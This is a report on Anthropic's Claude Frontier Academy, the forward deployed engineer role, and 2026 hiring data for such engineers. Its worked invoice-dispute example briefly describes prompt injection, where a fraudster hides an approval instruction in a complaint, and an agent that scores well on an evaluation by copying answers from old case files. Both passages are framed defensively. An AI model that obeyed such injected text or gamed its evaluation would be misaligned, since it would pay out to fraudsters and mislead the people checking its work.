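# Claude Frontier Academy and the 2026 shortage of AI deployment engineers

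## What does a deployment engineer do?

A deployment engineer is a software engineer who gets an artificial intelligence (AI) system working inside an organisation's operations, such as a bank's complaints desk or a factory's parts store. The job is part programming and part talking to people, because much of the information the system needs is known only to the staff. During 2026 AI companies, cloud providers, consulting firms and their customers competed for the few engineers who could do it. In October Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed $100 million to training 10,000 more by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*, 2026).

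Even a capable AI model needs engineers to make it work inside a particular company. A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, can read a contract, write software and draft a reply to an angry customer. But it comes without the company's price lists or habits, and it cannot open the company's accounts system until somebody builds a connection. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) quotes Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, who names proprietary data, existing systems and specific workflows as the big roadblocks. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) adds security rules that stop outside tools from connecting. The model's maker cannot solve these problems once for everybody, since each company's systems and rules are different.

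Most of the systems that deployment engineers work on are AI agents. An agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a search of the order book or a command that issues a refund, to carry out a task of many steps. Companies usually try an agent in a pilot, a limited trial, before deciding whether to use it widely. An agent is in production when it does real work for real users. Deployment engineers spend most of their effort getting agents from pilot to production.

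### Three titles for similar work

"Deployment engineer" covers anyone who does this work, whoever employs them. A forward deployed engineer (FDE) works for a technology supplier, which sends them to work inside a customer's organization. Anthropic's job advert, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, describes someone who builds production applications within customers' systems and travels 25 to 50 percent of the time. OpenAI's advert, also titled *Forward Deployed Engineer*, covers the whole project, from finding out what the customer needs to the final rollout, and lists adoption in production as a measure of success.

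A Frontier Deployed Engineer has completed Anthropic's new training scheme, the Academy, and remains employed by a customer or a consulting firm. *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) reports that employers nominate their own senior engineers. Each nominee needs a named Claude project to lead back at work.

The job titles are easy to confuse. Anthropic also shortens its new title to FDE, and in IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with two Anthropic executives, one of them uses the "Frontier" title for the company's own staff too. Other employers use the term even more loosely. The Singapore telecoms company Singtel advertises for FDEs, but its deployment engineers work in-house rather than being sent by a supplier. According to Lee (2026), in *The hottest new AI job*, they have so far built automation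 tools for Singtel's own human resources and marketing departments.

### A deployment from start to finish

In an invented example, a wholesaler of building materials sends out 20,000 invoices a month, and customers dispute about 600 of them. A typical complaint is that the invoice charges for 50 boxes of tiles when only 40 arrived. A clerk checks the order, the delivery note and the agreed price, then either refuses the claim or issues a credit note, which takes the overcharge off the customer's bill. The company wants an AI agent to handle these disputes. Lee says real projects take six weeks to six months. Rijo reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, work in groups of five or six on engagements of about 45 days.

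The engineer first has to choose a task narrower than "disputed invoices". Disputes about quantity and price suit an agent well because they come in by the hundred, the company has kept its past decisions, and a mistake seldom costs more than a few hundred dollars. Disputes about damaged goods depend on photographs and on how much the company values the customer, so the engineer leaves those to the clerks. Choosing well takes business judgement and some nerve. Rutgers University carries a job description for Claude Corps, a separate Anthropic programme, whose duties include telling a stakeholder "we shouldn't build that" when it is true. An engineer who cannot do so may spend three months on an agent that demonstrates well but doesn't save anyone work.

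The engineer next needs access to the data. The orders are in one database, the delivery notes are scanned images, and the price agreements are in a folder that belongs to the sales department, whose manager is slow to share it. Reading the scans and matching customer numbers is technical work, but the engineer also has to persuade the manager to open the folder. Getting access can take up the whole schedule. *Reflections on Palantir*, nabeelqu's memoir of eight years at the software company where the FDE title began, describes customers who bought pilots of 8 to 12 weeks that were spent entirely on getting access to data, with a rush in the last week to have something to show. Some of the resistance came from teams whose standing depended on controlling a data source. Some came from genuine security concerns, which Palantir eased by building access controls and audit trails into its software.

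With the records in hand, the engineer sits beside the clerks and writes down their unwritten rules. Clerks approve claims under $50 from long-standing customers without checking them, because checking costs more than paying. One depot dates its delivery notes a day late. One builder disputes the last invoice of every quarter but always pays eventually. nabeelqu calls this tacit knowledge and contrasts it with the flattened list of requirements that business software is usually built on. Patience and good questions matter more here than programming. If the engineer copies out the official procedure instead, the agent will follow it exactly and annoy the company's best customers. If clerks disagree about a rule, a manager has to settle it before anyone can put it into software.

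The wholesaler's accounts system dates from the 1990s, and its makers never expected other programs to use it. So the engineer writes a small connecting program that offers the agent a few fixed actions: find an order, fetch a delivery note, issue a credit. Anthropic lists a modern form of this connector, the MCP server, among the things its FDEs deliver. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. To work through a dispute, the agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order and the delivery note, finds that 40 boxes arrived, multiplies the ten missing boxes by the agreed price, and drafts the credit note and the reply. Building this takes ordinary software engineering, and it can go wrong in the usual ways. For instance, if the old system is slow to answer, the agent may try again and credit the customer twice.

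Before anyone relies on the agent, the engineer runs an evaluation, or eval, testing it on 500 disputes that the clerks closed last year and giving it only what the clerks could see at the time. Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 460 cases. The engineer reads the other 40 and finds that the clerk was wrong in 15 of them. The agent was wrong in the other 25, and 20 of those involve a discount that a salesperson promised by telephone and never recorded. The engineer therefore has the agent pass any dispute that mentions a promised discount to a person, which leaves five errors to investigate. In an advert for a related job, OpenAI asks for experience with evals, error analysis and success criteria that tighten over time. A high score can be misleading, because an agent can be right in 95 percent of cases and still fail on the largest claims. The agent can also score well by copying the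 answer if the old case files include the final credit note.

The wholesaler's security staff want to know what harm the agent could do. The engineer lets it read orders but not change customers' bank details, caps the credits it can issue without approval at $300, and logs its every action. The agent also faces a risk specific to language models, called prompt injection. A fraudster can hide a sentence in a complaint telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent may do so because it receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. It therefore makes sense to put the $300 cap in ordinary code, where no wording in an email can change it. The engineer needs a working knowledge of permissions and auditing, and also needs to meet the security staff early. An engineer who first meets them in the tenth week may learn that company policy forbids a connection the design depends on.

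Then the clerks have to learn to use the agent. During the month-long pilot, it only drafts decisions and the clerks make them. Lee describes winning over sceptical staff as a major part of the job. Some clerks will redo every case by hand, which saves no time. Others will trust the agent too much and approve every draft unread, which is worse because then nobody is checking. A good teacher shows both groups the agent's mistakes early, so they know which drafts to doubt. The Claude Corps description at Rutgers sets a practical target of turning three or four colleagues into the people others ask for help. If the month goes well, the company puts the agent into production by letting it issue small credits on its own.

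Deployment engineers eventually leave, and FDEs usually leave earlier than others, so they have to hand over the system. They find a permanent owner for it, write a runbook (instructions for operating and repairing it), and sit with the new owner while that person tries to break it. Clear writing and tidy code help, though nabeelqu says FDEs write code that gets the job done fast but with "technical debt and hacky workarounds". If the new owner cannot follow the code, they will not be able to update the agent when something changes, such as the price list.

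After that, the owner monitors the agent by counting how often clerks overrule it and reading a random sample of its decisions each week. A rise in corrections may mean that a depot has changed its delivery form, or that the supplier has replaced the model with a newer version that behaves slightly differently. The owner reruns the 500 old disputes as a test before each such change. Monitoring requires steadiness and skill with numbers. It fails when people lose interest, because an agent that has started to make mistakes still answers every email politely and on time, which makes the mistakes easy to miss.

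### Palantir and the spread of the role

The job took shape at Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses an organisation's data. Its early customers were intelligence and defence agencies, where, as Rijo explains, even a demonstration could require weeks of non-disclosure agreements and security clearances. Placing engineers with the customer avoided some of these delays. Shyam Sankar, now the chief technology officer, claims to have coined the title in 2007, after the chief executive, Alex Karp, asked why French restaurants were so good and told Sankar to build the equivalent for engineering. But the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dates the title to 2011.

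Palantir called its forward deployed engineers "Deltas" and its product engineers "Devs". A Dev worked on "one capability, many customers" and a Delta on "one customer, many capabilities", according to definitions that Rijo repeats. Until 2016, Palantir had more Deltas than other software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Palantir still calls the team Delta in its job advert *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*.

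nabeelqu joined as an FDE in 2015, moved to Toulouse for a year, and spent four days a week in the Airbus factory there. The team put work orders, missing parts and quality problems into one program, so that the people assembling the A350 airliner could see what was holding them up. nabeelqu, who owns Palantir shares, credits the software with helping to quadruple the pace of manufacturing. Meanwhile the product engineers turned such one-off work into general tools. FDEs kept having to import data by hand, for example, so the product engineers built a tool that imported it. Out of these tools grew Foundry, the platform that Palantir launched in 2016, which took over much of the custom work and drew many Deltas back into product engineering. By nabeelqu's figures, Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, was 80 percent in 2023, against 32 percent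 at the consulting firm Accenture.

That history made the role attractive to AI companies, which also had a powerful general product that each customer needed to fit to its own data. OpenAI set up its FDE team in 2025. By August of that year, Orosz was describing a hiring spree among start-ups and larger firms, including the finance software company Ramp, which had about 15 FDEs. Job postings kept rising through 2026.

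### Consultants, sales engineers and other programmers

A deployment engineer builds for one organisation and has to understand how it runs, whereas an ordinary software engineer builds a feature once for many users and may never meet any of them. Employers still ask for solid programming in their job adverts, and many suppliers expect their FDEs to improve the core product as well.

A sales engineer shows a potential buyer that a product could work, usually before anyone signs a contract. A deployment engineer has to make it work on the buyer's own systems. Rijo notes that OpenAI similarly distinguishes FDEs from its solutions architects, who rarely write code on customers' infrastructure. In practice, deployment engineers sometimes help with sales too. Orosz found that many start-ups offer undecided customers an FDE's help to close the deal. Anthropic lists its own FDE job under Sales.

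Consulting is the most similar job. A client pays a consultant for advice, and the work may end with a report, while an FDE is expected to leave a running system behind and tell the supplier's product team what they learned from the customer. But many consultants also build software, and Orosz describes some suppliers that treat their FDEs as technical consultants. Deloitte's *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advert from one of the largest consulting firms, is a borderline case. The engineer works alongside the client's staff and builds working software quickly, as a Palantir FDE would, but is employed by Deloitte, which does not make Palantir's product. "Deployment engineer" describes the post accurately, but "forward deployed engineer" does so only if a consulting firm counts as the supplier of another company's software.

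## What did Anthropic promise, and how does the training work?

Anthropic launched Claude Frontier Academy on 2 October 2026 and committed $100 million to it. By the end of 2027 the company wants to have trained 10,000 people as Frontier Deployed Engineers. Five consulting firms (Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey) have engineers in the first cohorts, as do three customers (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the American bank Morgan Stanley and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk) and other organisations that Anthropic did not name. *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* (Kelly, 2026) gives the target as "more than 10,000", but Anthropic's own figure is 10,000.

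Anthropic also uses the name "Academy" for its online courses and certification exams, and it expects to add programmes for executives and office workers. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, said the $100 million goes only to the Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*). Anthropic has not published how much of the money will go to instructors, premises and the cost of running Claude. The sum is separate from the $100 million that Anthropic committed in March to its network of consulting firms.

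When Millward asked how the company had arrived at 10,000, Corfield gave no calculation. He said the job needs technical understanding, business understanding and a drive to do something transformational with new technology, and that few people have all three. He said Anthropic therefore had a duty to make sure there were "plenty of them". He was scornful of other training announcements ("1 million of these and 5 billion of those") and said Anthropic was making its own exams hard to pass.

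The target cannot be based on the market's total need, because Corfield predicted in August that companies would need millions of trained people, as Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*. Anthropic says it is concentrating on a much smaller group because, inside the companies it works with, a few highly skilled people produce an outsized share of the results from AI, but it gave no figures. Even if Anthropic is right, skill may not be the whole explanation, since managers tend to give their most promising projects to their best people.

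### From nomination to badge

Employers nominate participants through their account team or partner manager at Anthropic, according to APPSO's *Claude砸1亿美元办培训班，你的第一张AI文凭要来了？*, a Chinese article that draws on the programme's website. The residency opened in early access, with cohorts in San Francisco, New York and London. Shambhavi, who heads go-to-market strategy and operations for partnerships at Anthropic, told Millward that small specialist consultancies could take part as well as very large ones.

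The nominees must still write code. Anthropic chooses among them based on their engineering fundamentals, their communication skills, and their experience of building with large language models and helping other people adopt AI. They need not have built an agent before, which is a little surprising because familiarity with agents comes first in the list of traits that Shambhavi gave in the interview reported by IT之家. Presumably Anthropic believes that a good engineer can learn about agents quickly, but that learning to write sound software or persuade a sceptical manager takes more than a few days. Corfield added curiosity to Shambhavi's list.

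Each nominee must bring a named project. Shambhavi said that while Anthropic was building the programme, people consistently told it that applying Claude to real work was what made the training real. The employer has to choose a suitable task before the first class, so a company that is struggling to choose one may have nobody to send. The rule will also make the results harder to interpret. Experienced engineers whose employers have already backed a project would often succeed without any training, so a high success rate among graduates would only partly reflect the training itself.

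The training opens with four days in person. Anthropic's engineers and instructors licensed by the company teach small classes that mix people from different employers. For three days the participants build a Claude system for a simulated company, working from the first request through a security review to the handover. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, the exercise includes choosing the use case. The skills on the programme's website, as APPSO lists them, cover much of a real deployment: picking a problem worth solving, building with the company's own systems and data, getting the security staff to approve the result and teaching colleagues to use it. The technical stages are easier to simulate than a reluctant manager or the staff's unwritten rules.

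On the fourth day, participants take a graded practical on an unfamiliar scenario, so memorising the class's solution is little help. Those who pass receive an interim credential, the Claude Resident Engineer badge. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, welcomed the use of a simulated deployment instead of tests of separate technical skills, though Accenture has engineers in the first cohorts.

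It is hard to assess people who work with AI, because the AI can do much of the work. APPSO describes an Anthropic study from January 2026 in which 52 developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library called Trio. One group could use AI to help write the code, and the other wrote it by hand. In a quiz right after, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked for explanations generally scored better. The study was small, and Academy residents are senior engineers who may not show the same gap. Still, finding errors in an agent's work is a large part of the job, and a resident could have Claude build most of a project without getting better at finding them. Anthropic's recruiters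 had run into a related problem when Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced, came close to the best human result on one of their programming tests after two hours and some human hints.

After the four days, the resident goes back to work and leads the named project for 12 weeks, using the employer's data and taking the system through the employer's security review. Anthropic engineers support each cohort, and residents can also ask one another for help. Anthropic took the idea from medicine, where new doctors learn from practitioners, work on real cases and face an assessment. The comparison is generous to the Academy, because a medical residency in the United States lasts at least three years in a hospital full of senior doctors, while an Academy resident has 12 weeks and may well know more about AI agents than any of their colleagues. But the resident is already an experienced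 engineer and learns on the systems they will go on using.

Twelve weeks is a reasonable length for a modest project, though nabeelqu saw Palantir pilots of that length spent entirely on getting access to data. An employee should find this easier than a visiting engineer, because they already have some of the access and know who controls the rest. It is less clear where consultants would do their projects. Millward and Kanchwala both say the project takes place at the resident's own organisation, which for a consultant could mean the consulting firm itself. A project there would be easier to finish than one for a client, but less like the job.

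At the end of the 12 weeks, residents take a further assessment, and those who pass earn the Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027, which fits the timetable, since an engineer who started classes on 5 October 2026 would finish the residency around 1 January. In early December 2026, nobody had yet earned the badge, so there was no work by badge holders to judge.

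Anthropic has not disclosed whether it charges employers, and if so how much, how many people are in each cohort, or what share of them pass. The pass rate will matter most, because Corfield wants both a hard exam and 10,000 graduates. If too few people pass, Anthropic will have to miss the target or make the exam easier, and outsiders would struggle to notice an easier exam without published pass rates.

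### The cost per engineer and the weekly intake

The $100 million comes to $10,000 for each of the 10,000 engineers, which has to pay for four days of teaching, two assessments and 12 weeks of support. The employer probably spends more, since it keeps paying the resident's salary. If a senior engineer costs $200,000 a year, for example, the four days of classes cost the employer about $3,000 and the 12 weeks about $46,000. For the $46,000, the employer gets 12 weeks of work on a project it chose, which is a good bargain if the project was worth doing anyway.

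The deadline is demanding if "trained" means having earned the final badge. Engineers need four days of classes and then another 12 weeks, so the last residents must start by about Monday 4 October 2027 to finish by 31 December. That is a little over 52 weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic would have to start about 190 people every week, with no break for holidays, to reach 10,000.

This assumes that everybody passes. If only four in five do, 12,500 people have to start, or nearly 240 a week. If everybody passed but only 50 a week started during the last three months of 2026, while the scheme was in early access, the other 9,350 would have to start in about 39 weeks, which is also nearly 240 a week.

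Anthropic can probably find enough classrooms and teachers. With 20 people to a class, 190 people a week would fill nine or ten classes, or about three in each of the three cities, and licensed instructors can teach many of them. Supporting the residents afterwards is harder. At 190 a week, about 2,300 engineers would be partway through their 12 weeks at any one time, each with a different project. If one Anthropic engineer could look after 20 residents, the company would need about 115 engineers to support them all. Those engineers would need the skills that Anthropic calls the hardest to find, and it also needs people with those skills for its own customers. Corfield said in August, "We're a small organization from a head count perspective" (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*).

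The target is easier to reach if "trained" means only that an engineer has passed the four-day part. The last class could then start on 27 December 2027, which gives Anthropic 64 weeks instead of 52 and lowers the weekly intake by less than a fifth, to about 155. Anthropic would benefit more from no longer needing thousands of residents to lead a real project and pass a second assessment.

Anthropic's wording could refer to either badge. "Frontier Deployed Engineer" is the title on the final badge, which favours counting only the people who earn that one, and Kanchwala reports the aim as certifying 10,000 people. But Anthropic used the verb "train" in its announcement. When the company reports its progress, readers will need to know which badge it is counting.

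### Certifications, Basecamp and Claude Corps

Anthropic already teaches or examines far more people than the residency will take. The table compares the residency with Anthropic's other programs. The figures for the Claude Corps fellowship come from Anthropic, and the rest come from Millward.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they do | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency | Senior engineers whose employers nominate them | Four days in person, then 12 weeks leading a project, with two assessments | Target of 10,000 by the end of 2027 |
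| Claude certifications | Mainly staff of consulting firms | A supervised exam for a particular role | More than 175,000 issued by October 2026 |
| Basecamp | Anthropic's own staff and its partners | An immersive course on the curriculum of Anthropic's applied AI staff | About 4,000 people have finished |
| Claude Academy | Anyone | Online study, with a choice of 27 courses | About 8 million visitors in its first weeks |
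| Claude Corps | People with under two years of full-time work | A year's paid work at an American nonprofit | 1,000 planned, starting with 100 in October 2026 |

Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes four exams: one on everyday use of Claude, one on building applications, and two, at different levels, on designing whole systems. The testing company Pearson checks candidates' identities and supervises the exams. A pass shows that a person can answer questions about the work under exam conditions. The final residency badge should show that they have led a real deployment, which is closer to what a customer is paying for. Geoffroy Pajot, head of AI partnerships at Capgemini, said that clients want people who know how to solve real problems and do not ask about "certification counts or training volume".

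Anthropic reported 10,000 certified consultants in June, 36,000 in July and 75,000 at the end of August. By then it had issued about 85,000 certifications at nearly 2,000 partner companies. Five weeks later it announced more than 175,000 certifications across 46,000 companies.

The August and October figures probably cover different populations, because the number of firms with certified staff is unlikely to have risen from 2,000 to 46,000 in five weeks. About 42,000 companies had registered as members of Anthropic's partner network by August, so 46,000 may be the October total of registered members, many of them with no certified staff. The October count may also include customers' employees, whom the August count of partner companies left out. Neither figure is a count of people, because one person can hold several certifications.

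A deadline may also explain some of the growth. Anthropic ranks its partner firms partly by how many certified people they have, and the top tier requires 1,000. It had scheduled a review of the rankings for 1 October, the day before it announced the Academy, so firms close to a threshold had good reason to send people to exams in September. Individuals want the credential too. Corfield told Millward that an event in Bengaluru, meant to certify 5,000 people, had a waiting list of 29,000. The waiting list is strong evidence that workers think a Claude certification will help their careers, though only weak evidence that employers cannot fill posts.

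Basecamp is the scheme most like the residency, since both are based on how Anthropic prepares its own engineers. About 4,000 people had finished Basecamp by October 2026. Anthropic now promises to train two and a half times as many in 15 months, through a longer programme with exams it intends to make difficult.

The online Claude Academy has a similar name, but it is a free introduction that requires no nomination. Its website opened in September and has had 8 million visitors, many of whom may have looked at one page and left. The free Anthropic Partner Academy, a platform for consulting firms, is a better guide to demand for online study. By July 2026, more than 400,000 people had completed training there that year.

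Claude Corps is for people at the start of their careers. Anthropic has committed an initial $150 million to place 1,000 fellows with nonprofits, such as a food bank in Texas and the YMCA in Charlotte, for a year each. That is $150,000 per fellow, 15 times the figure for a resident, and more than half of it goes on the fellow's $85,000 salary. After an intensive opening course, fellows have five hours of training a week, or about 250 hours over the year, compared with roughly 30 hours in the residency's four days. Like residents, they learn by taking responsibility for real work. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* describes at least one project that each fellow owns from start to finish. The difference in cost gives some idea of what Anthropic saves by training experienced engineers whose employers continue to pay them.

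### Was it the first of its kind?

Anthropic calls the Academy "the first of its kind from an AI company", but Anthropic was not the first AI company to offer training. OpenAI was already running an online OpenAI Academy in 2025, and that September it announced a scheme that aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030.

The claim is more plausible for the residency alone, which is what Corfield applied it to in the October interview. No other AI company appears to have put engineers from its customers and consulting partners through in-person classes, a graded practical, a 12-week project at their own employer and a second assessment. Salesforce, the business software company, announced a plan in May 2026 to recruit 1,000 people early in their careers as "AI builders", according to IT之家, but the Academy's residents already have jobs.

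The closest precedent comes from the software company Palantir. Since 2023 it has run bootcamps of up to five days in which customers' employees build an application on their own data alongside Palantir's engineers. A bootcamp uses real data from the first day, unlike the Academy's simulated company. But a bootcamp ends once the application works, while an Academy resident has 12 more weeks to get theirs through a security review and into use.

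## How scarce were deployment engineers in 2026, and what did companies pay for them?

Employers advertised for far more deployment engineers in 2026 than in earlier years, but that alone does not mean there was a shortage. Economists define a shortage as employers being unable to fill posts at the going wage. A café chain that doubles its branches will advertise for twice as many baristas, but it may fill every post within a week.

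Labor shortages usually end on their own, because employers who cannot hire raise their offers, which attracts more applicants and leads some other employers to do without. A shortage lasts longer if employers are slow to raise pay or if newcomers need years to learn the job. During a shortage, jobs stay open longer than usual, pay rises faster than it does for similar workers, and employers begin to accept applicants they would previously have rejected.

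By these tests, the evidence for 2026 is mixed. Demand soared, and at least one large employer hired in a hurry, but nobody appears to have published data on how long FDE posts stayed open or a consistent yearly record of FDE pay. The case for a shortage is strongest for engineers who had already put several AI systems into production, and weak for programmers in general because technology companies were laying them off.

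### How fast did demand grow?

Most of the figures come from companies that collect online job adverts, and Lightcast's are among the most widely quoted. Fore reports that Lightcast found over 1,000 percent more adverts for FDEs between January and August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and over 4,600 percent more than in 2023. Adverts for technology jobs in general rose only 13 percent. On the jobs website Indeed, adverts for software developers rose 14 percent in the year to April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

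Other organisations counted different things. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) gives Indeed's own figures for FDEs, and IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) gives those for India. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) covers jobs that employers created worldwide, apparently including some managers. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* (July 2026) covers open adverts with the job title anywhere in their text. Paraform, a recruiting firm, counts adverts on its own platform and quotes a count by the data company Bloomberry. The table gives each result as a multiple, so a rise of 1,000 percent appears as 11-fold.

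| Who counted | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | January–August 2025 to January–August 2026 | More than 11-fold |
| Lightcast | 2023 to January–August 2026 | More than 47-fold |
| Indeed | April 2025 to April 2026 | 8-fold |
| Indeed, India only | June 2025 to June 2026 | 19-fold |
| LinkedIn | 2023 to 2025 | 42-fold |
| LinkUp | 2022–2023 to early 2026 | More than 15-fold |
| Bloomberry | One year | Nearly 13-fold |
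| Paraform | Early 2025 to early 2026 | 4.5-fold |

Lightcast's two figures together imply that adverts in the first eight months of 2025 ran at only about four times the 2023 level, whereas LinkedIn reports 42-fold growth between 2023 and 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is that LinkedIn started from a smaller number, because it was counting new AI jobs and few FDEs worked on AI in 2023. Lightcast's records go back to 2010 and include years of recruiting by Palantir, which placed more FDE adverts than any other company up to 2025, according to IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025). Lightcast also told IT Brew that adverts grew fivefold in 2024 alone, which is hard to reconcile with fourfold growth from 2023 to 2025 unless recruiting dipped in early 2025 or Lightcast counted different job titles the second time.

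Indeed's growth figure depends heavily on the starting month. Its series rose 729 percent from April 2025 to April 2026. Huxiu's *硅谷爆火的AI岗位，年薪百万，正成为AI就业的新风口* (2026), a Chinese account of the same data, starts three months earlier, in January 2025, and reports a rise of 5,230 percent, or about 53-fold.

Indeed's most quoted absolute numbers are probably index values that somebody mistook for numbers of adverts. Exponent reports that adverts grew from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026. If 5,330 is 5,230 percent above the level of January 2025, then the January level was exactly 100, and statisticians often set a series to 100 in its first month. Salesforce quotes Indeed for a rise of 800 percent between January and September 2025, which would put September at 900 on the same scale, between the two April values.

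LinkUp counted roughly 300 open adverts throughout 2022 and 2023 and more than 5,000 by early 2026, with almost all the growth in the last year. Irina Nazarova, who runs Evil Martians, a software consultancy that sells FDE services, puts American adverts at just over 7,300 for the first nine months of 2026 (*Forward deployed engineers*, 2026).

LinkUp counted the adverts open at one time, while Nazarova gives a running total, which should be much larger. If each advert stayed up for three months, 5,000 open adverts would mean about 15,000 over nine months. LinkUp's method may explain part of the gap, because it would count an advert for a salesperson who will "work with our forward-deployed engineers". At the other extreme, FDE Pulse's *FDE Market Intelligence* (2026) draws on a small tracking site that was following only 134 open adverts in April.

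The occupation is small on any of these counts. LinkUp finds 7 to 8 million open adverts in the United States at any time, so about one in 1,500 is for an FDE. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 331,445 American adverts in 2025 for jobs developing AI systems, a category that includes deployment. Nazarova's figure is equivalent to about 9,700 adverts a year, or 3 percent of that total. Few companies employed any FDEs before the boom. Pave (2025), which collects pay data from about 9,000 client companies, found FDEs at 1.24 percent of them in September 2025, or about 110.

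### New jobs or new titles?

Some of the growth comes from companies giving existing jobs a new title, which adds FDEs on paper but doesn't add people who can deploy AI. According to Andreessen Horowitz, cited by Nazarova, Palantir began by giving the title to the solutions engineers and integration engineers it already had. At Salesforce, Sarah Khalid had been a "Success Architect" for three years when a restructuring turned her into an FDE, a job she says she hadn't planned on and couldn't fully define. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* said the FDE practice Deloitte named in December 2025 looked like "a consulting rebrand with better vocabulary".

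Deployment engineers are hard to count even if every employer is sincere. TechScoop's *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are Becoming the Delivery Layer for Enterprise AI* points out that the job is not yet a standard occupation. Grouping similar titles may mix architects who give advice before a sale with engineers who spend months building the system. Counting only one exact title misses people who do the work under another name, such as the "Senior AI Solutions Deployment Developer" in an advert that LinkUp found.

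Fashion probably accounts for some of the demand too. Aaron Zelinger, a former Palantir FDE who co-founded the software company Closure, told IT Brew that some start-ups copy Palantir's approach "regardless of whether or not it's the right decision for their business". These start-ups really are trying to hire, so their adverts count as demand. But they may stop advertising once the fashion passes, which would leave engineers who trained for these jobs with fewer openings.

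Renaming and fashion probably don't explain all of the growth. Paraform's count, the slowest-growing in the table, rose 4.5-fold in a year when the wider market for software developers grew by about a seventh, although some of that rise may reflect growth in Paraform's platform. Companies were also putting billions of dollars into new businesses set up mainly to employ these engineers.

Growth may have slowed by late summer, at least in India. Job adverts there stood at 19 times the previous year's level in June 2026, nearly 16 times in July and just over six times in August. Indeed says demand eased after June, but the year-earlier baseline was also rising because the title had begun to catch on by then. Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* found that Americans searched the web for the phrase a few hundred times a month until mid-2025, then 3,781 times that July and about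 17,000 times a month by September 2026.

Valletta Software takes the web searches as a sign that the role is still growing. It prefers them to histories reconstructed from adverts still open today, which undercount jobs in earlier months because employers have since filled those posts and taken the adverts down. That criticism is fair, but searches are a poor substitute because many of the people searching are presumably looking for a job, and more candidates would make a shortage less likely.

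### The 2,000 "elite" engineers

Christian & Timbers, a firm that recruits executives and senior engineers, tried to count FDEs rather than job adverts. Its six-month *Study*, announced in July 2026, mapped more than 17,000 FDEs in the United States through LinkedIn, professional networks, direct contact and the engineers' deployment histories. The researchers also interviewed more than 250 senior executives at 180 companies and more than 300 engineers, and surveyed 80 executives at Fortune 500 companies. They concluded that only about 2,000 of the 17,000 were "elite".

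To count as elite, an engineer must have worked inside large companies repeatedly, put AI into production there and delivered measured business results. Christian & Timbers says it estimated the number of these engineers by two independent methods and got about 2,000 each time. One method used an analysis of more than 300 engineers. If those 300 were a random sample, about 35 would have been elite, and the true total could be from about 1,400 to 2,600 from sampling error alone. A recruiter's contacts are seldom a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

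The definition almost guarantees a small group, because few companies had put AI agents into production before 2025 and so few engineers could have done it several times by the middle of 2026. Whether an engineer qualifies also depends on the customer. An engineer who builds an excellent system may not qualify if the company never measures the savings or its managers cancel the project for other reasons. Another may qualify largely because the customer was well organised. In its announcement, Christian & Timbers gave no minimum number of deployments and no threshold for a measurable result.

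The firm also has a commercial interest in a low count. Employers pay it to find such people, and they have more reason to do so if they believe that only 2,000 people can do the job. Its president, JC Christian, leads its work on building "elite" FDE teams. The count could still be right, but no one without such an interest has repeated it.

The total of 17,000 is also uncertain. *Forward deployed engineers in the modern AI enterprise* (Andrews, 2026), an analysis of more than 3,000 FDE profiles for the recruiting software company Findem, found that Palantir employed half of all FDEs in the United States. Half of 17,000 would be 8,500 engineers, which is implausible for a company of Palantir's size. Christian & Timbers must have used a much broader definition, or counted many people who took the title after Andrews collected the profiles. The 17,000 total is again about 3 percent of CSET's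 estimate of 519,000 AI development workers in the United States.

Both counts point to Palantir as the main source of experienced people. Christian & Timbers traced nearly 80 percent of its elite group to the company. Palantir had a head start of more than a decade, so it probably did train many of the best. But recruiters also look there first, and they may overlook someone who has done the same work at an insurance company with the title "systems analyst".

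Christian & Timbers predicted that demand for FDEs would grow by about 2,100 percent, or 22-fold, by the end of 2026. It also estimated that new programmes at the large technology companies would need 8,500 to 10,000 more people than job adverts showed. If the 17,000 already had jobs, these new posts would add 50 to 60 percent to the workforce, so the 22-fold forecast must refer to something much smaller, perhaps the number of adverts. The estimate of new posts is more useful. It comes to four or five openings for every elite engineer, although many of them don't require an elite engineer.

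### Were posts hard to fill?

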